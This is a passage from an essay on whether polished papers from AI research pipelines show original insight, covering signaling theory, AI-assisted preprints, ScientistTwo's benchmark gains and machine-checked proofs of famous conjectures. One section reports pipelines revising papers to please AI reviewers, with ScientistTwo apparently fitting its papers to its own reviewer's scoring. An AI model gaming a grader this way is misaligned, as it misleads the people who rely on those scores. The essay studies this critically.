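Each of the other differences comes from a single study. Several designs show that agents are good at engineering, but the claim that their papers are more rigorous than people's is based on two AI judges and one laboratory's pipeline. The gap of 20% to 90% in new concepts comes from one research area and a selected set of human papers. Only the theory-building study found that AI theories get higher ratings and that models revise their theories more readily.

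The evidence on novelty is mixed. AI judges rated agents' research slightly less novel than people's, and the continual-learning comparison found a large gap, but in the shadow evaluations the originality scores were no lower than the other scores. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as new. Both graders in the shadow evaluations acknowledged that an agent can propose a fresh hypothesis, but it can do so without turning the hypothesis into a method that other researchers will use.

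The size of the gap also seems to depend on how carefully someone had selected the human work.

| Comparison | Human side | How the AI systems did |
|---|---|---|
| Theory building | 73 scholars doing the same task | As well or better individually |
| Society of 936, preprints | Matched preprints | About equal outside one laboratory |
| Epoch's tasks | Standard for employees | Below it on every task in November |
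| Society of 936, continual learning | Papers accepted by major conferences | Far fewer new concepts |
| Shadow evaluations | Standard of a top conference | Clear rejections |
| Station | Three papers selected for talks | Recovered 62.7% of the findings |

The AI systems did best against ordinary researchers and ordinary preprints, and worse against work that conferences or employers had selected. Selection may explain this, but so may differences between the tasks. Theory building was the most clearly defined task, with a numerical score for each prediction, while open-ended projects give agents more opportunities to choose badly. Most of the other evidence comes from machine learning, so it reveals little about mathematics. In that field, Torres reports, mathematicians are organizing to understand a computer-checked proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis.

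To separate the effect of selection from the effect of the task, researchers would have to give people and agents the same open question, budget and deadline, then grade every result without knowing who produced it. They would also have to count the projects that people abandoned, since a published human paper often follows several failed attempts.

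## Does a well-made paper show an original insight?

Few readers can run comparisons like these. Someone who comes across an impressive paper from a pipeline usually has only the text, and may reason as follows:

1. This paper is well written, well cited and methodologically consistent.
2. Papers like that have usually come from people who understood their subject and had something new to say.
3. So whoever or whatever produced this one probably did too.

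A reader can judge the writing directly and look up the references in a few minutes. Consistency is harder to judge because the reader has to compare the paper with its files. When Luo and colleagues gave a language model only the text, it detected faulty studies at about the rate expected by chance. A reader without the files therefore knows only that the paper looks consistent. Even if the files are available and everything matches, whether the paper shows an original insight depends on why good papers were ever evidence of good ideas.

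### Why good writing was evidence

Economists call an action a costly signal if it shows a hidden quality because people who lack that quality would find it too expensive. The idea comes from a 1973 article by Michael Spence. Suppose that publishing a paper is worth ten weeks of a researcher's time. Writing a clear one takes five weeks for someone who understands the subject, and 15 weeks for someone who has to work out what each paragraph should mean. Only the researcher who understands the subject will bother, so a clear paper is evidence of understanding. In general, the signal works when:

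cost with understanding < benefit of publishing < cost without understanding

If a tool lets researchers with and without an original insight write a clear paper in a week, both will write one, and clarity will no longer distinguish them. In *Honest signaling in academic publishing*, Tiokhin, Panchanathan and colleagues (2021) apply signaling theory to journals. They suggest that weak work may be harder to make compelling, and show that a larger difference in the effort required makes it easier to deter authors from sending weak papers to leading journals.

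Language models reduce that difference. *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (2026) cites a randomized experiment in which ChatGPT cut the time people spent on professional writing tasks by 40% and raised the rated quality by 18%. A pipeline reduces the difference further, since its operator may not write anything. In *Ignore the Writing*, Kostakos (2026) describes the traditional paper as "proof of work", in which referees took clear prose as a sign of clear thought, and argues that AI has ended that connection. Kostakos offers no data, but the theory of costly signals predicts the same result.

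Good prose has always been better evidence of understanding than of novelty. A good textbook shows that its author understands the subject, but it may contain no new results. In *The Verification Bottleneck*, Achim (2026) cites a related distinction by the economist Glenn Ellison between the importance of a contribution and the craftsmanship of its presentation. AI makes that craftsmanship easier to achieve, whether or not the contribution matters.

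Signals can sometimes stay informative when they become easier to produce. Vaccari (2026), in *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling*, models people who use AI to show their ability, for example in a job application. AI reduces the effort for everyone and narrows the difference between strong and weak applicants. Strong applicants can still stand out in some conditions, either by producing something too elaborate to be worth imitating or by providing evidence that AI can't easily replace, such as a supervised work trial. Elaborate work is a poor signal from a pipeline, because a more elaborate paper may take only a little more computing, whether the idea is good or bad. A supervised trial might still be informative, but it would be evidence from outside the paper.

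### The same paper, before and after

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 papers contain an original idea. Before language models, 60 of those 100 were well made, and so were 135 of the other 900. A well-made paper therefore had a 31% chance of containing an original idea (60 of 195). Now suppose that pipelines make 95% of the papers with an original idea well made, and 90% of the rest. The chance falls to about 10.5% (95 of 905), close to the 10% for all papers.

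| | Before | With pipelines |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with an original idea that are well made | 60% | 95% |
| Papers without one that are well made | 15% | 90% |
| Chance of an original idea if the paper is well made | 31% | 10.5% |
| Chance of an original idea if the paper is badly made | 5.0% | 5.3% |

Even when people wrote papers without automated help, most well-made papers had no original idea. If 10% of papers are original, a well-made paper is more likely than not to be original only if original papers are well made more than nine times as often as the rest. For example, if 60% of original papers are well made, fewer than 7% of the rest could be. The claim that good papers have "usually" come from people with something new to say is therefore doubtful even for that period, unless original ideas are much more common than one in ten.

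In the last row, bad presentation roughly halves the probability of an original insight in both columns, because few papers with original ideas are badly made when a pipeline can fix the presentation. Kostakos recommends that referees mostly ignore the writing. That is good advice when the writing is good, but a confused paper from a capable pipeline is still a reason for doubt.

The change also affects people who don't use AI. Suppose that half of all papers come from pipelines, that a tenth of pipeline papers and a tenth of the rest have an original idea, and that readers can't tell which papers came from pipelines. Then 77.5% of original papers and 52.5% of unoriginal ones are well made, and good presentation raises the probability of an original idea only from 10% to 14%. An author who spent months making a difficult idea clear gets much less credit for it than before.

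### What happened to complex writing

The best evidence that this has begun to happen comes from *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, published in *Science*. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) examined 2.1 million preprints from January 2018 to June 2024, drawn from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, which together cover most of the natural and social sciences.

To detect AI assistance, the researchers had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023. They compared word frequencies in the two versions, then flagged newer abstracts that resembled the rewritten ones. They measured the writing's complexity by sentence length and syllables per word. As a stand-in for quality, they checked whether preprints from 2023 onward had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024.

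Papers with more complex writing were more likely to be published if they showed no signs of AI assistance, but less likely if they were AI-assisted. This pattern held in all three repositories, and the writing in AI-assisted papers was also more complex on average. Kusumegi and colleagues found the same reversal in referees' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024. They also found it when they measured promotional language instead of complexity. They conclude that complex AI-generated language often hides a weak contribution.

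That conclusion is plausible, but the study doesn't establish it. Its measure of complexity rewards long words and sentences, so a very clear paper might score low. Publication is also an imperfect measure of quality because referees often disagree. The detection method misses authors who edit the AI's text heavily, so the flagged group may contain a larger share of careless authors, which could explain some of the reversal. Referees may also have recognized the AI's style and marked papers down for it. Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge that they can't show cause and effect, and that their data predate the more capable reasoning models.

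The study is about people who used AI to help write their papers, so it doesn't measure pipelines. But it shows that the same feature of a text can be evidence for quality in one group of papers and against it in another. The invented numbers are based on a milder assumption, that good presentation from a pipeline isn't evidence either way.

Hiring is a useful parallel because employers eventually learn whether the person they hired could do the job. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied applications for coding jobs on Freelancer.com. Before language models, an application one standard deviation more tailored to the job improved a worker's chances as much as lowering the price by $26, when prices ranged from $30 to $250. Employers had good reason to value tailoring then, because it predicted who would complete the job successfully. It stopped predicting this after language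 models became common. Among applications written with the platform's own AI tool, the more tailored ones had taken less effort.

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied the same platform in *Signaling in the Age of AI* and found that the correlation between tailored letters and callbacks fell by 52% after the tool arrived, while employers relied more on work histories. Research papers may have lost less value as evidence than cover letters, because a paper contains some of the work itself and a letter only promises good work. But the parts of a paper that resemble a cover letter, such as an introduction explaining why the question matters, have probably lost about as much.

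Readers of papers may make a similar substitution. In Kuhle's model (*AI-Augmented Research*, 2026), readers have limited time to check papers. As papers become easier to write, readers check a smaller share of them, ignore unknown authors and trust famous ones. Kuhle cites an experiment in which 23% of referees recommended rejecting a paper when it carried only the name of a Nobel laureate, 48% when it was anonymous and 65% when it carried only the name of the laureate's junior co-author. Reputation is some evidence about a person's next paper, but a poor guide to a new pipeline. If AI reduces the effort of checking papers faster than the effort of writing them, readers in the model check more papers from both unknown and famous authors.

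### Pipelines optimize what readers see

Many pipelines revise their papers until they look good to a reviewer. *Autonomous Research Agents* describes how The AI Scientist uses its automated reviewer to decide which results are worth keeping. CycleResearcher is trained with an AI reviewer's scores as the reward, so it learns to write papers that such a reviewer scores highly.

*Prompt-to-Paper* (2026) describes a bioinformatics pipeline that revises its manuscript for 60 rounds by default. It generally keeps a revision only if the overall score rises, or if the score stays the same and the aspect it was trying to improve does better. According to Pfister, Google's ScientistTwo goes through simulated peer review until an AI "meta-reviewer" accepts the paper or the system reaches a set number of rounds.

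Some of these revisions improve the research. Every ten rounds, the bioinformatics system looks for a gap in its own study and runs new experiments. ScientistTwo can change its main idea and repeat the experiments that depend on it. But a paper's score can rise without any improvement in the research. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) raised AI reviewers' scores just by having a language model rewrite the papers.

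If a pipeline keeps revising until its paper is fluent and well organized, those qualities reveal little about the idea it started with. Similarly, a student who has seen the exam questions may also have learned the subject, but a high mark no longer shows it. Human authors also revise to please referees, but few have time for 60 rounds.

### Contribution and insight

So far, "an original idea" has meant both a frontier contribution, which is a property of the work, and insight, which is a property of whoever did the work. Philosophers make a similar distinction about creativity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023) notes that people call a person, a process or a product "creative".

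In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, the philosopher Margaret Boden (2004) distinguishes two kinds of newness. An idea is psychologically creative if it is surprising, valuable and new to the person who has it. It is historically creative if, as far as anyone knows, nobody has had it before. Boden imagines a girl of twelve who has never read *Macbeth* but compares the healing power of sleep to someone knitting up a raveled sleeve. The idea is new to her, even though Shakespeare had it first. She would deserve less credit if an adult had steered the conversation and mentioned some of the key ideas.

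A new idea doesn't guarantee insight, since someone could hit on it by chance and never see why it works. Three variations on Don Swanson's fish oil hypothesis show how novelty and insight can occur separately.

Suppose that in 1986 Swanson and a pipeline had independently written the same paper, word for word, proposing that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's syndrome. The two papers would make the same contribution and should be judged equally important, because they would give doctors the same hypothesis and the same reasons to test it.

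Two papers with the same text could still differ in the insight behind them. Swanson might have understood why thinner blood should help, while the pipeline picked fish oil at random from thousands of possible links and added a standard explanation. The reverse is also possible. Because the text is the same in both cases, we can't tell which happened from the text alone.

An explanation is stronger evidence of insight when it comes from a person working without help than when it comes from a pipeline, if the person would rarely write it without understanding it and the pipeline often would. The same explanation would also be weaker evidence if the person had asked a language model to write it, so the distinction isn't prejudice against machines.

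In an example from the *Stanford Encyclopedia*, someone admires an arrangement of stones on a beach and calls it creative, then learns that the waves put them there. They may no longer call it creative but still find it beautiful. On some accounts, calling something creative always assumes something about how it came about. Similarly, learning how a pipeline reached a result can change how much insight a reader sees in the result without making it less useful.

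**Independent rediscovery.** Suppose someone today trains a pipeline only on articles from before 1986, and it proposes fish oil for Raynaud's. The proposal contributes nothing to medicine, which has had the hypothesis for 40 years, but the pipeline may have had as much insight as Swanson. The usual example from the history of science is calculus, which Newton and Leibniz developed independently. The philosopher Maria Kronfeldner argues that what matters in such cases is that the creator didn't copy the idea.

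Swanson's work is probably in an ordinary language model's training data, so a model that proposes fish oil for Raynaud's syndrome may just be repeating it. Gupta and Pruthi found a clearer case in AI-generated proposals that presented existing methods under new names, which is not a contribution and takes little insight. Google's AI co-scientist provides better evidence of insight, because it proposed a mechanism for the spread of mobile DNA that researchers had found but not yet published. Even so, much of the background could have come from earlier papers. Rediscovery can therefore be good evidence of insight, but only for readers who know what information the system already had.

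Suppose that in 1986 someone had asked a pipeline, "Could fish oil help people with Raynaud's?" The pipeline searches the articles on both subjects, finds the connection through blood thickness and writes the paper. The contribution is real, but the person took the original step of putting fish oil and Raynaud's together, and may be the only one who understood why the question was worth asking. The pipeline might still have understood why the answer was plausible, so it would be wrong to credit either with all the insight.

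The finished paper would look the same whether a person or the pipeline chose the question, so only a provenance record would show how it was chosen. Both can also play a part. For the simulated job market paper at Agents4Science, ChatGPT suggested the idea and a person recognized its value.

Some philosophers would deny that a pipeline could have insight in any of these cases. In 1843, Ada Lovelace wrote that Charles Babbage's proposed computer had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything". A few philosophers also argue that only an agent can make something creative, and some of them add that the agent must do so intentionally. But the philosopher Marta Halina argues that the Go program AlphaGo showed something like insight when it simulated moves beyond those its training recommended. Boden (2009) writes in *Computer Models of Creativity* that whether computers can "really" be creative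 is a philosophical question rather than a scientific one.

Good presentation doesn't show that a pipeline had an original insight, whether or not machines can have insight. If they can't, there was no insight for the paper to show. Even if they can, a reader needs evidence that would be less likely without insight, and good presentation no longer provides much of it.

### Four objections

**Most human papers are incremental too.** That is a good reason not to demand a breakthrough from every pipeline, but it also weakens the argument from good presentation for human and automated papers alike. Suppose that only 2% of papers have an important original idea. Even under the old conditions, when good presentation multiplied the odds by 4, a well-made paper would have had only a 7.5% chance of containing one. If important ideas are that rare, readers need stronger evidence than good presentation,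 whether a person or a machine wrote the paper.

People also form new ideas by recombining old ones. Swanson's hypothesis is a good example, since both halves were already in print. Boden counts unfamiliar combinations of familiar ideas as one of three forms of creativity, along with exploring an existing style of thought and changing its rules. Old parts alone are therefore not a reason to dismiss a pipeline's idea.

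But Boden also points out that a computer can produce new combinations forever, and that a valuable one needs an intelligible link between its parts. Someone then has to judge whether the link is worth anything. In 2004, Boden thought this would require knowledge as rich as a person's and equally subtle ways of making and judging links. Language models now have the knowledge, but evidence on how well they judge research ideas is mixed.

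Recombination can also stop leading to new areas. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (DeBardeleben, 2026) describes a system that built a network of concepts over as many as 2,000 rounds. After a few hundred, its new concepts no longer took the network further from its starting point, although it kept finding new links between the concepts it had. Some of those links may be valuable, but a fluent paper about one doesn't show that it is, because a language model can write fluently about any link.

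The most serious objection is that models good enough to write well may also think well, because the same advances have improved both abilities. DeBardeleben lists several mathematical results from OpenAI's models, including a disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that it had given about 4,000 open problems. We can no longer reasonably assume that a language model can only imitate the style of good research.

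Good writing can be evidence about which model wrote a paper. Suppose half of a set of papers come from an old model, which writes well in 20% of its papers and has an original idea in 2%. The other half come from a new model, which writes well in 95% and has an original idea in 10%. Assume that within each model's papers, the quality of the writing is unrelated to the quality of the idea. A random paper then has a 6% chance of containing an original idea, while a well-written one has an 8.6% chance because it probably came from the new model.

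Once readers know which model wrote a paper, the quality of the writing gives them no further evidence of an original idea. The new model's well-written papers have the same 10% chance of containing one as its other papers. This assumes that a model writes equally well whether or not its idea is original, which may not be quite true of real models, since a confused idea can be harder to explain. But the mathematical results are impressive because of the proofs, many of which a computer has checked. The model could presumably have written equally polished manuscripts about problems it failed to solve.

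**Lack of evidence for insight isn't evidence against it.** This holds when good presentation is about as likely with an original idea as without one. In the pipeline example, good presentation leaves the probability of an original idea at about 10%. A reader who dismisses the paper because "anyone could generate that" and a reader who is impressed by the prose make opposite mistakes, since both infer too much about the idea from its presentation.

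A missing explanation is evidence against insight when a researcher with insight would probably have included one. Suppose that 80% of researchers who understood why a method should work would explain the reason in their paper, and that 40% of those who didn't would still offer a convincing explanation. The lack of an explanation then multiplies the odds of insight by 20/60, or one third. The missing justification in the study of arithmetic expressions is a similarly moderate reason to doubt that the system understood its own hypothesis. A fluent justification would have raised the odds only by a factor of 80/40, or 2, and by even less for a pipeline that can write a convincing justification for almost anything.

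## Evidence that would show a frontier contribution

A frontier contribution can also come without good presentation. In November 2026, the number theorist Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, as about 17 million lines of computer code. No paper accompanied it, but independent programs checked every step within days.

Such a check is one of four kinds of evidence that don't depend on how a paper reads. The other three are beating published results, passing a laboratory test, and proving useful to other researchers. A frontier contribution has to be true, new and significant, and most of this evidence strongly supports only one or two of these. Whether a person or a machine had the idea is a separate question.

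### Beating published results

ScientistTwo, the Google pipeline that tries to improve on published methods, starts with a problem from a recent machine-learning paper. Gusev and Bernal Neira note that people supply the problem together with its datasets and performance measures. The system then works through these steps:

1. It lists the limitations of the published method, generates ideas for overcoming them and ranks the ideas by an automatic novelty score.
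2. It reproduces the published method on part of the data, tries its own ideas there and discards those that do much worse.
3. It tests the promising ideas on the full benchmark, where they have to beat the published result.
4. It uses the successes and failures to write better ideas, then picks the best one.
5. It removes parts of the new method to see which ones matter, and may revise the method again.
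6. It writes the paper and revises it through simulated peer review, running extra experiments to answer criticisms.

Pfister tested the system on 107 problems from papers at three leading conferences. It beat the published method on 86 of them, by 25.2% on average. Pfister describes the system as a "scientific pioneer capable of pushing the frontiers of human discovery".

A few very large gains pull up the average. The median gain was 7.7%, and both figures leave out the 21 problems on which the system failed. Counting those as zero lowers the average to about 20%. One success is a method for forecasting data such as electricity use and exchange rates. It looks up similar patterns from the past, separates slow trends from fast fluctuations, and learns how much weight to give each. Its average squared error was about 2.5% lower than the best earlier method's, and it did better on six of seven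 datasets.

An audit of 49 of the papers reran the code and reproduced every claimed result. It found no invented references among 1,814, and the code matched the stated method in every paper. A version of the system without the agents that correct such faults produced 19 invented references, and the code and text disagreed in 11 of its 50 papers. The audit shows that the 49 papers are consistent, but a reproducible gain doesn't necessarily come from a new idea.

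A pipeline can beat a published method just by tuning that method's settings more carefully than the original researchers did. Pfister compares ScientistTwo with AutoSOTA, a system that mainly searches for better settings. On the same 33 papers from NeurIPS 2025, AutoSOTA's median gain was 3.7% and ScientistTwo's was 7.0%. On four papers from ICLR 2026, AutoSOTA did better, with a median of 5.0% against 2.2%. Its changes to those four were edits of a few lines at most and added no new component to any algorithm. Tuning alone might therefore have produced part of ScientistTwo's gain.

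The published record may also be out of date. *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes an agent system whose task was to find an open problem and improve on the best known result. In one run, it was about to claim an improvement on a record of 215, but an automatic audit showed that it had rediscovered a code that was already public.

ScientistTwo uses scores on the same benchmarks to decide which ideas to keep, which one to select and whether a revision replaces the current method. The stages Pfister lists don't include a final test on data not used for these choices. If 20 versions of a method are no better than the published one, and chance gives their measured scores a standard deviation of 1%, the best of the 20 will look about 1.9% better on average. Selection could therefore explain many small gains, but it could explain a gain of 7.7% only if the benchmarks were much noisier.

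ScientistTwo uses an AI reviewer called ScholarPeer to help revise its drafts, and ScholarPeer accepted 91.9% of the final papers. A Stanford AI reviewer that the system had not used accepted 72.1%. In a test on 49 of the problems, the first round of revision raised the Stanford reviewer's acceptance rate from 49% to 73.5%, so the extra experiments probably helped. The second round raised ScholarPeer's average score from 6.9 to 7.6 out of 10, but the Stanford reviewer's average went from 5.8 to 5.7. The system seems by then to have been fitting its papers to ScholarPeer's scoring.

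Nine human experts also scored 33 of ScientistTwo's papers and rated them on par with accepted human papers overall. They slightly preferred the methods in the human papers and the experiments in ScientistTwo's. Their six criteria included motivation, soundness and experiments, but not originality.

ScientistTwo has probably made some modest frontier contributions of the kind found in most accepted papers, namely better methods for tasks that researchers already care about. Nobody intervened during the runs, so the ideas came from the system, but people had already chosen the problems. Pfister concedes that the papers don't consistently match those that conferences select for special presentations, and hopes that future work will go beyond "local algorithmic refinements". Researchers would need fresh data, equally well-tuned baselines and a search for earlier versions of each idea to find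 out which of the 86 results are new methods that work better.

### Machine-checked proofs

A proof doesn't have these problems with data. In a proof assistant such as Lean, a small core program called the kernel checks every step, no matter who or what wrote the proof.

The **Riemann hypothesis**, from 1859, concerns the zeta function ζ(s), which encodes the prime numbers. It states that every zero of ζ(s) has real part 1/2, except the "trivial" zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. If the hypothesis is true, the number of primes up to x differs from its expected value by at most a constant times √x × log x.

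*A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that Alpöge released 175,187 files containing around 819,000 theorems and lemmas and no comments. The proof also covers the generalized hypothesis for the Dirichlet L-functions, a family of related functions. Andrew Sutherland of MIT and others looked for hidden assumptions and ran the proof through several independently written kernels. They also confirmed that the final theorem uses the definition of the Riemann hypothesis already in Lean's standard library.

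*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that the proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms. On 25 November, Luke Sernau, working with colleagues at Anthropic and with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than 1/200 of the original length. Six kernels accepted it, and there is no longer any reasonable doubt that the theorem is true.

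The usual way to multiply two n × n matrices (tables of numbers) takes about n³ operations. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applying his method repeatedly to blocks of a larger matrix reduces the exponent from 3 to log₂ 7, or about 2.81. Later work reduced it to about 2.37, and it could get arbitrarily close to 2 if a long-standing conjecture is true.

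OpenAI has released an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. At that exponent, doubling n multiplies the work for very large n × n matrices by 2^2.25, or about 4.8, instead of 8 with the standard method. A paper from October 2026 gave the faster method, and a 111-page paper on 24 November added a proof that no method can have a lower exponent. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes the second paper, whose proof a computer has partly checked.

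Both results are frontier contributions by AI. A Lean proof doesn't establish that a theorem is new or important, but the history of these problems does. Mathematicians had tried to solve them for decades or longer, and thousands of published results assume the Riemann hypothesis. For an obscure theorem, a reader would still have to search the literature for an earlier proof and find out whether anyone needed the result.

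Neither result is known to come from a pipeline that surveys a literature and chooses its own question. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Claims It Has Proved the Exact Limit of Matrix Multiplication*, describes the source of the October result only as an unnamed internal model. People had posed the question long before. Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, developed the proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude between early October and mid-November. Alpöge steered the work toward a known method for a related problem, and credits Claude with the decisive idea for adapting it.

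The results therefore show that AI can answer questions at the frontier, but not that it can choose them. There is one partial exception. On the way to the matrix result, the OpenAI model proved something nobody had asked it for, a limit on the task of deciding whether all the items in a list are different. According to *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026), this was the first proof that a task of this kind needs a circuit of simple logic gates that grows faster than the list. There is no sign that the model recognized the proof's importance. OpenAI didn't notice it either, and two outside mathematicians pointed it out after publication.

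### Proof without understanding

When Alpöge released the proof, nobody could explain it from beginning to end. Alpöge admitted to not having mastered large parts of it. A prose version drafted with Claude ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Alpöge chose not to publish it.

Other people began trying to understand the proof almost immediately. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides it into 14 components and identifies one hard step, an estimate of certain sums over prime numbers. The rest of the argument, which derives the Riemann hypothesis from that estimate, is much easier to follow. With the help of three AI systems, Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide to the proof in the style of ordinary number theory. As of 22 November, the guide reduced the hard step to 13 numbered hypotheses but proved none of them outright, so readers who wanted to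 follow the reasoning still had to take those hypotheses on trust, even though the theorem was certain.

*If math is more than proof* (Sanderson, 2026) describes a common view among mathematicians that proofs were always a stand-in for their true goal, human understanding. A machine-generated proof that nobody understands is a worse stand-in. Sanderson proposes giving academic credit for "motivated explanations", which would help a reader see why an argument works. *An experimental AI-math challenge* (Tao, 2026) invited mathematicians to use AI to improve their understanding rather than replace it. The challenge concerned Siegel zeros, hypothetical exceptions to the generalized Riemann hypothesis.

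A proven theorem is true, and researchers can use it right away, even if they don't understand the proof. But much of the value of a great proof is in methods that work on other problems, and people can't easily reuse a method they don't understand. These proofs may therefore become more significant as people explain them, though those explanations won't show whether Claude or the OpenAI model understood the arguments when it produced them.

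### Laboratory confirmation

A claim about a protein, a drug or a material needs a physical test. David Baker's research group used a model to design proteins with functions not seen in nature, then made the proteins to check whether the model was right. The Bullshit Machines, a website about language models, calls this step critical. A model can produce any number of convincing designs, so the designs alone are weak evidence.

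Some laboratory results are easy to interpret. Researchers used the genome models Evo 1 and Evo 2 to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and tests found 16 viable viruses. A virus that couldn't reproduce would have failed, however plausible its genome looked.

Other results are open to dispute. Uzwyshyn describes a robot laboratory in Berkeley that tried to make 58 materials predicted by AI. It reported 41 successes in 17 days, but other chemists later questioned how many it had made cleanly. A powder can contain several compounds, so someone has to confirm that the predicted one is present and isn't a known material with a similar structure. The 58 attempts are also weak evidence about the roughly 380,000 other predictions unless the laboratory chose its targets at random.

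Three of the five drugs that the AI co-scientist picked for leukemia inhibited leukemia cells in a dish, which doesn't show that they would treat patients. How much credit the system deserves also depends on how other drugs would have done. Five drugs picked at random would produce three or more successes less than 1% of the time if one in ten comparable drugs inhibits these cells, but half of the time if half of them do.

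A confirmed result can be useful even if nobody knows why it works. The CRESt system combined AI models with laboratory robots and tested more than 900 catalyst recipes in three months. The best recipe improved performance per unit cost 9.3-fold. That measurement supports a claim about the catalyst, and a literature search could show that the recipe is new. But testing many recipes with a good measuring instrument can turn up such a result without any insight into the chemistry.

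### Later use by others

Significance is the hardest property to establish at publication. Bengt Nordén, a former chair of the Nobel Committee for Chemistry, told Scientific American that a prizewinning discovery must be useful, have a large impact and open the way to further understanding. Other researchers have to use or build on a result before anyone can judge it by that standard.

Some kinds of use are better evidence than others. A citation in an introduction may show only that someone had heard of the work. When a laboratory builds an instrument that would fail if the result were false, and the instrument works, that is evidence that the result is true and useful. Researchers quickly made serious use of the faster method for matrix multiplication. Within weeks, *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) explained the result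 and gave an explicit algorithm. Outside researchers have also proved the result independently.

Other researchers have set up an effort to repair OpenAI's original manuscripts. Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) write in *oai-math-revised* that the manuscripts can be hard to understand and can have incomplete citations, and they invited students, professors and enthusiasts to help improve them. The four organizers' decision to take this on is some evidence that they consider the results worth having.

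But whether other researchers use a result also depends on how much attention it gets. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reports that hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December for a talk on the proof. Don Swanson's fish oil hypothesis had led to almost no further work after 15 years, even though a trial supported it.

A lack of follow-up is strong evidence against a famous laboratory's widely read result, but very weak evidence against an obscure result. Suppose each researcher who reads about a useful result has a 1% chance of building on it. If 1,000 researchers read about it, someone will almost certainly build on it. If only ten read about it, the chance that nobody builds on it is 0.99^10, or about 90%. The problem is worse for a pipeline that produces hundreds of papers a week, because few people will read any particular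 one.

By the time other researchers have tested a pipeline's results, its developers may have replaced the model several times. Later use is therefore more helpful for deciding which old results mattered than for assessing the newest system.

### Finding out who had the idea

None of the four kinds of evidence shows who deserves credit. Credit became a prominent issue in September 2026, when OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) describes the debate that followed over what people and machines had each contributed.

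Philosophers disagree about what credit for a discovery requires. On one view, a discoverer must have abilities such as competence, awareness of its own thinking or general understanding of the subject. Duede and Friedman, in *Epistemic Gaps and the Attribution of (AI) Discovery*, reject this view and argue that discovery depends on successfully dealing with gaps in knowledge. If they are right, a machine can make a discovery without having had an insight. But a reader who wants to know whether the human author of an AI-assisted paper had an insight still needs evidence about how the work was done.

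A good provenance record has dated entries for each instruction, idea, choice and result, including the unsuccessful ones. If a person typed the central hypothesis before the system had suggested anything similar, the person probably contributed it. *XScientist* (2026) describes software that keeps such a history in a form that other people or systems can check and continue. The paper treats the record as separate from the scientific claim, which experts still have to assess.

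A record made during the work is more reliable than one made afterwards. The timeline of the Riemann proof is useful, but Claude compiled it later by searching through the earlier work. Even a complete log can mislead, since a person might type in an idea that came from a colleague or another AI system. A log also doesn't show what people understood, since someone can approve a good suggestion without seeing why it is good.

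Witnesses can supply some of this missing evidence. On the day Alpöge released the proof, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a draft of a separate proposed proof by Alessandro Masullo. *Hurried Announcement* (Vakil, 2026) describes it as "all human, with no AI". The draft alone couldn't establish that, but Brian Conrad had studied it for months and given Masullo extensive feedback. A colleague who has watched an argument develop can often tell whether its author understands it.

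Authors can also say which of their ideas are new. *This is normal bad work* (Huiberts, 2026) argues that anyone who proves a theorem must at least explain which steps needed new ideas and which were already well known, and it criticizes OpenAI for failing to credit ideas properly in its manuscripts. Without that information, a reader can't easily tell an original step from one the model learned from somebody else's paper.

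**Preregistration.** Researchers preregister a study by publishing a dated plan before they collect the data, which makes it harder to invent an explanation afterwards. If a person predicts a surprising result, gives a reason and turns out to be right, that is some evidence of insight. Swanson, for instance, proposed fish oil before the trial in Albany. However, the prediction could come from a language model, and a pipeline can register many predictions with little effort. If each has a 5% chance of coming true by luck, about five out of 100 will succeed. A reader therefore needs to see all of the predictions and a record of who made them.

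**Reporting every run.** *DeepScientist* (2025) describes a system that generated about 5,000 ideas, tested about 1,100 of them and beat the best human methods on three tasks, by 183.7%, 1.9% and 7.9%. These counts help readers see how much of its success came from searching widely. *Infinity Machine* reports an autonomous run that took 1 hour 42 minutes, cost $9.86 and found nothing new. Readers need reports of such runs to estimate how often the system succeeds.

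A full list of a pipeline's papers can also provide evidence of human judgment. Suppose a pipeline writes 100 papers and ten turn out to be important. A person who picks ten at random will find one important paper on average. If a person picks ten before anyone has tested them and six turn out to be important, luck is a very unlikely explanation. The person has shown an ability to recognize good ideas, even if the machine generated all of them. Readers couldn't see this if the person published only the six successes.

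An examiner can test an author's understanding by asking about things that the paper doesn't discuss. For example, someone might have asked Swanson whether fish oil should help a patient whose blood was already thin. Anyone who understood the proposed mechanism would have expected little benefit, while someone who had only memorized the paper might not have known what to say. The examiner can also ask why the author tried one approach before another, and which result would have made them give up. The author has to answer without AI assistance, because otherwise a language model may have supplied the answers.

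Questioning tests what the author understands now, so it can't show who had the idea first. Alpöge plans to study the Riemann proof and explain it to others, and may eventually understand all of it, but that wouldn't change who came up with each step. An examiner can question a language model too, but a new session may have no memory of the original work. Its answers would then show only what it can work out from the paper.

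The table summarizes how strong each kind of evidence is for each property.

| Evidence | Truth | Novelty | Significance | Who had the idea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
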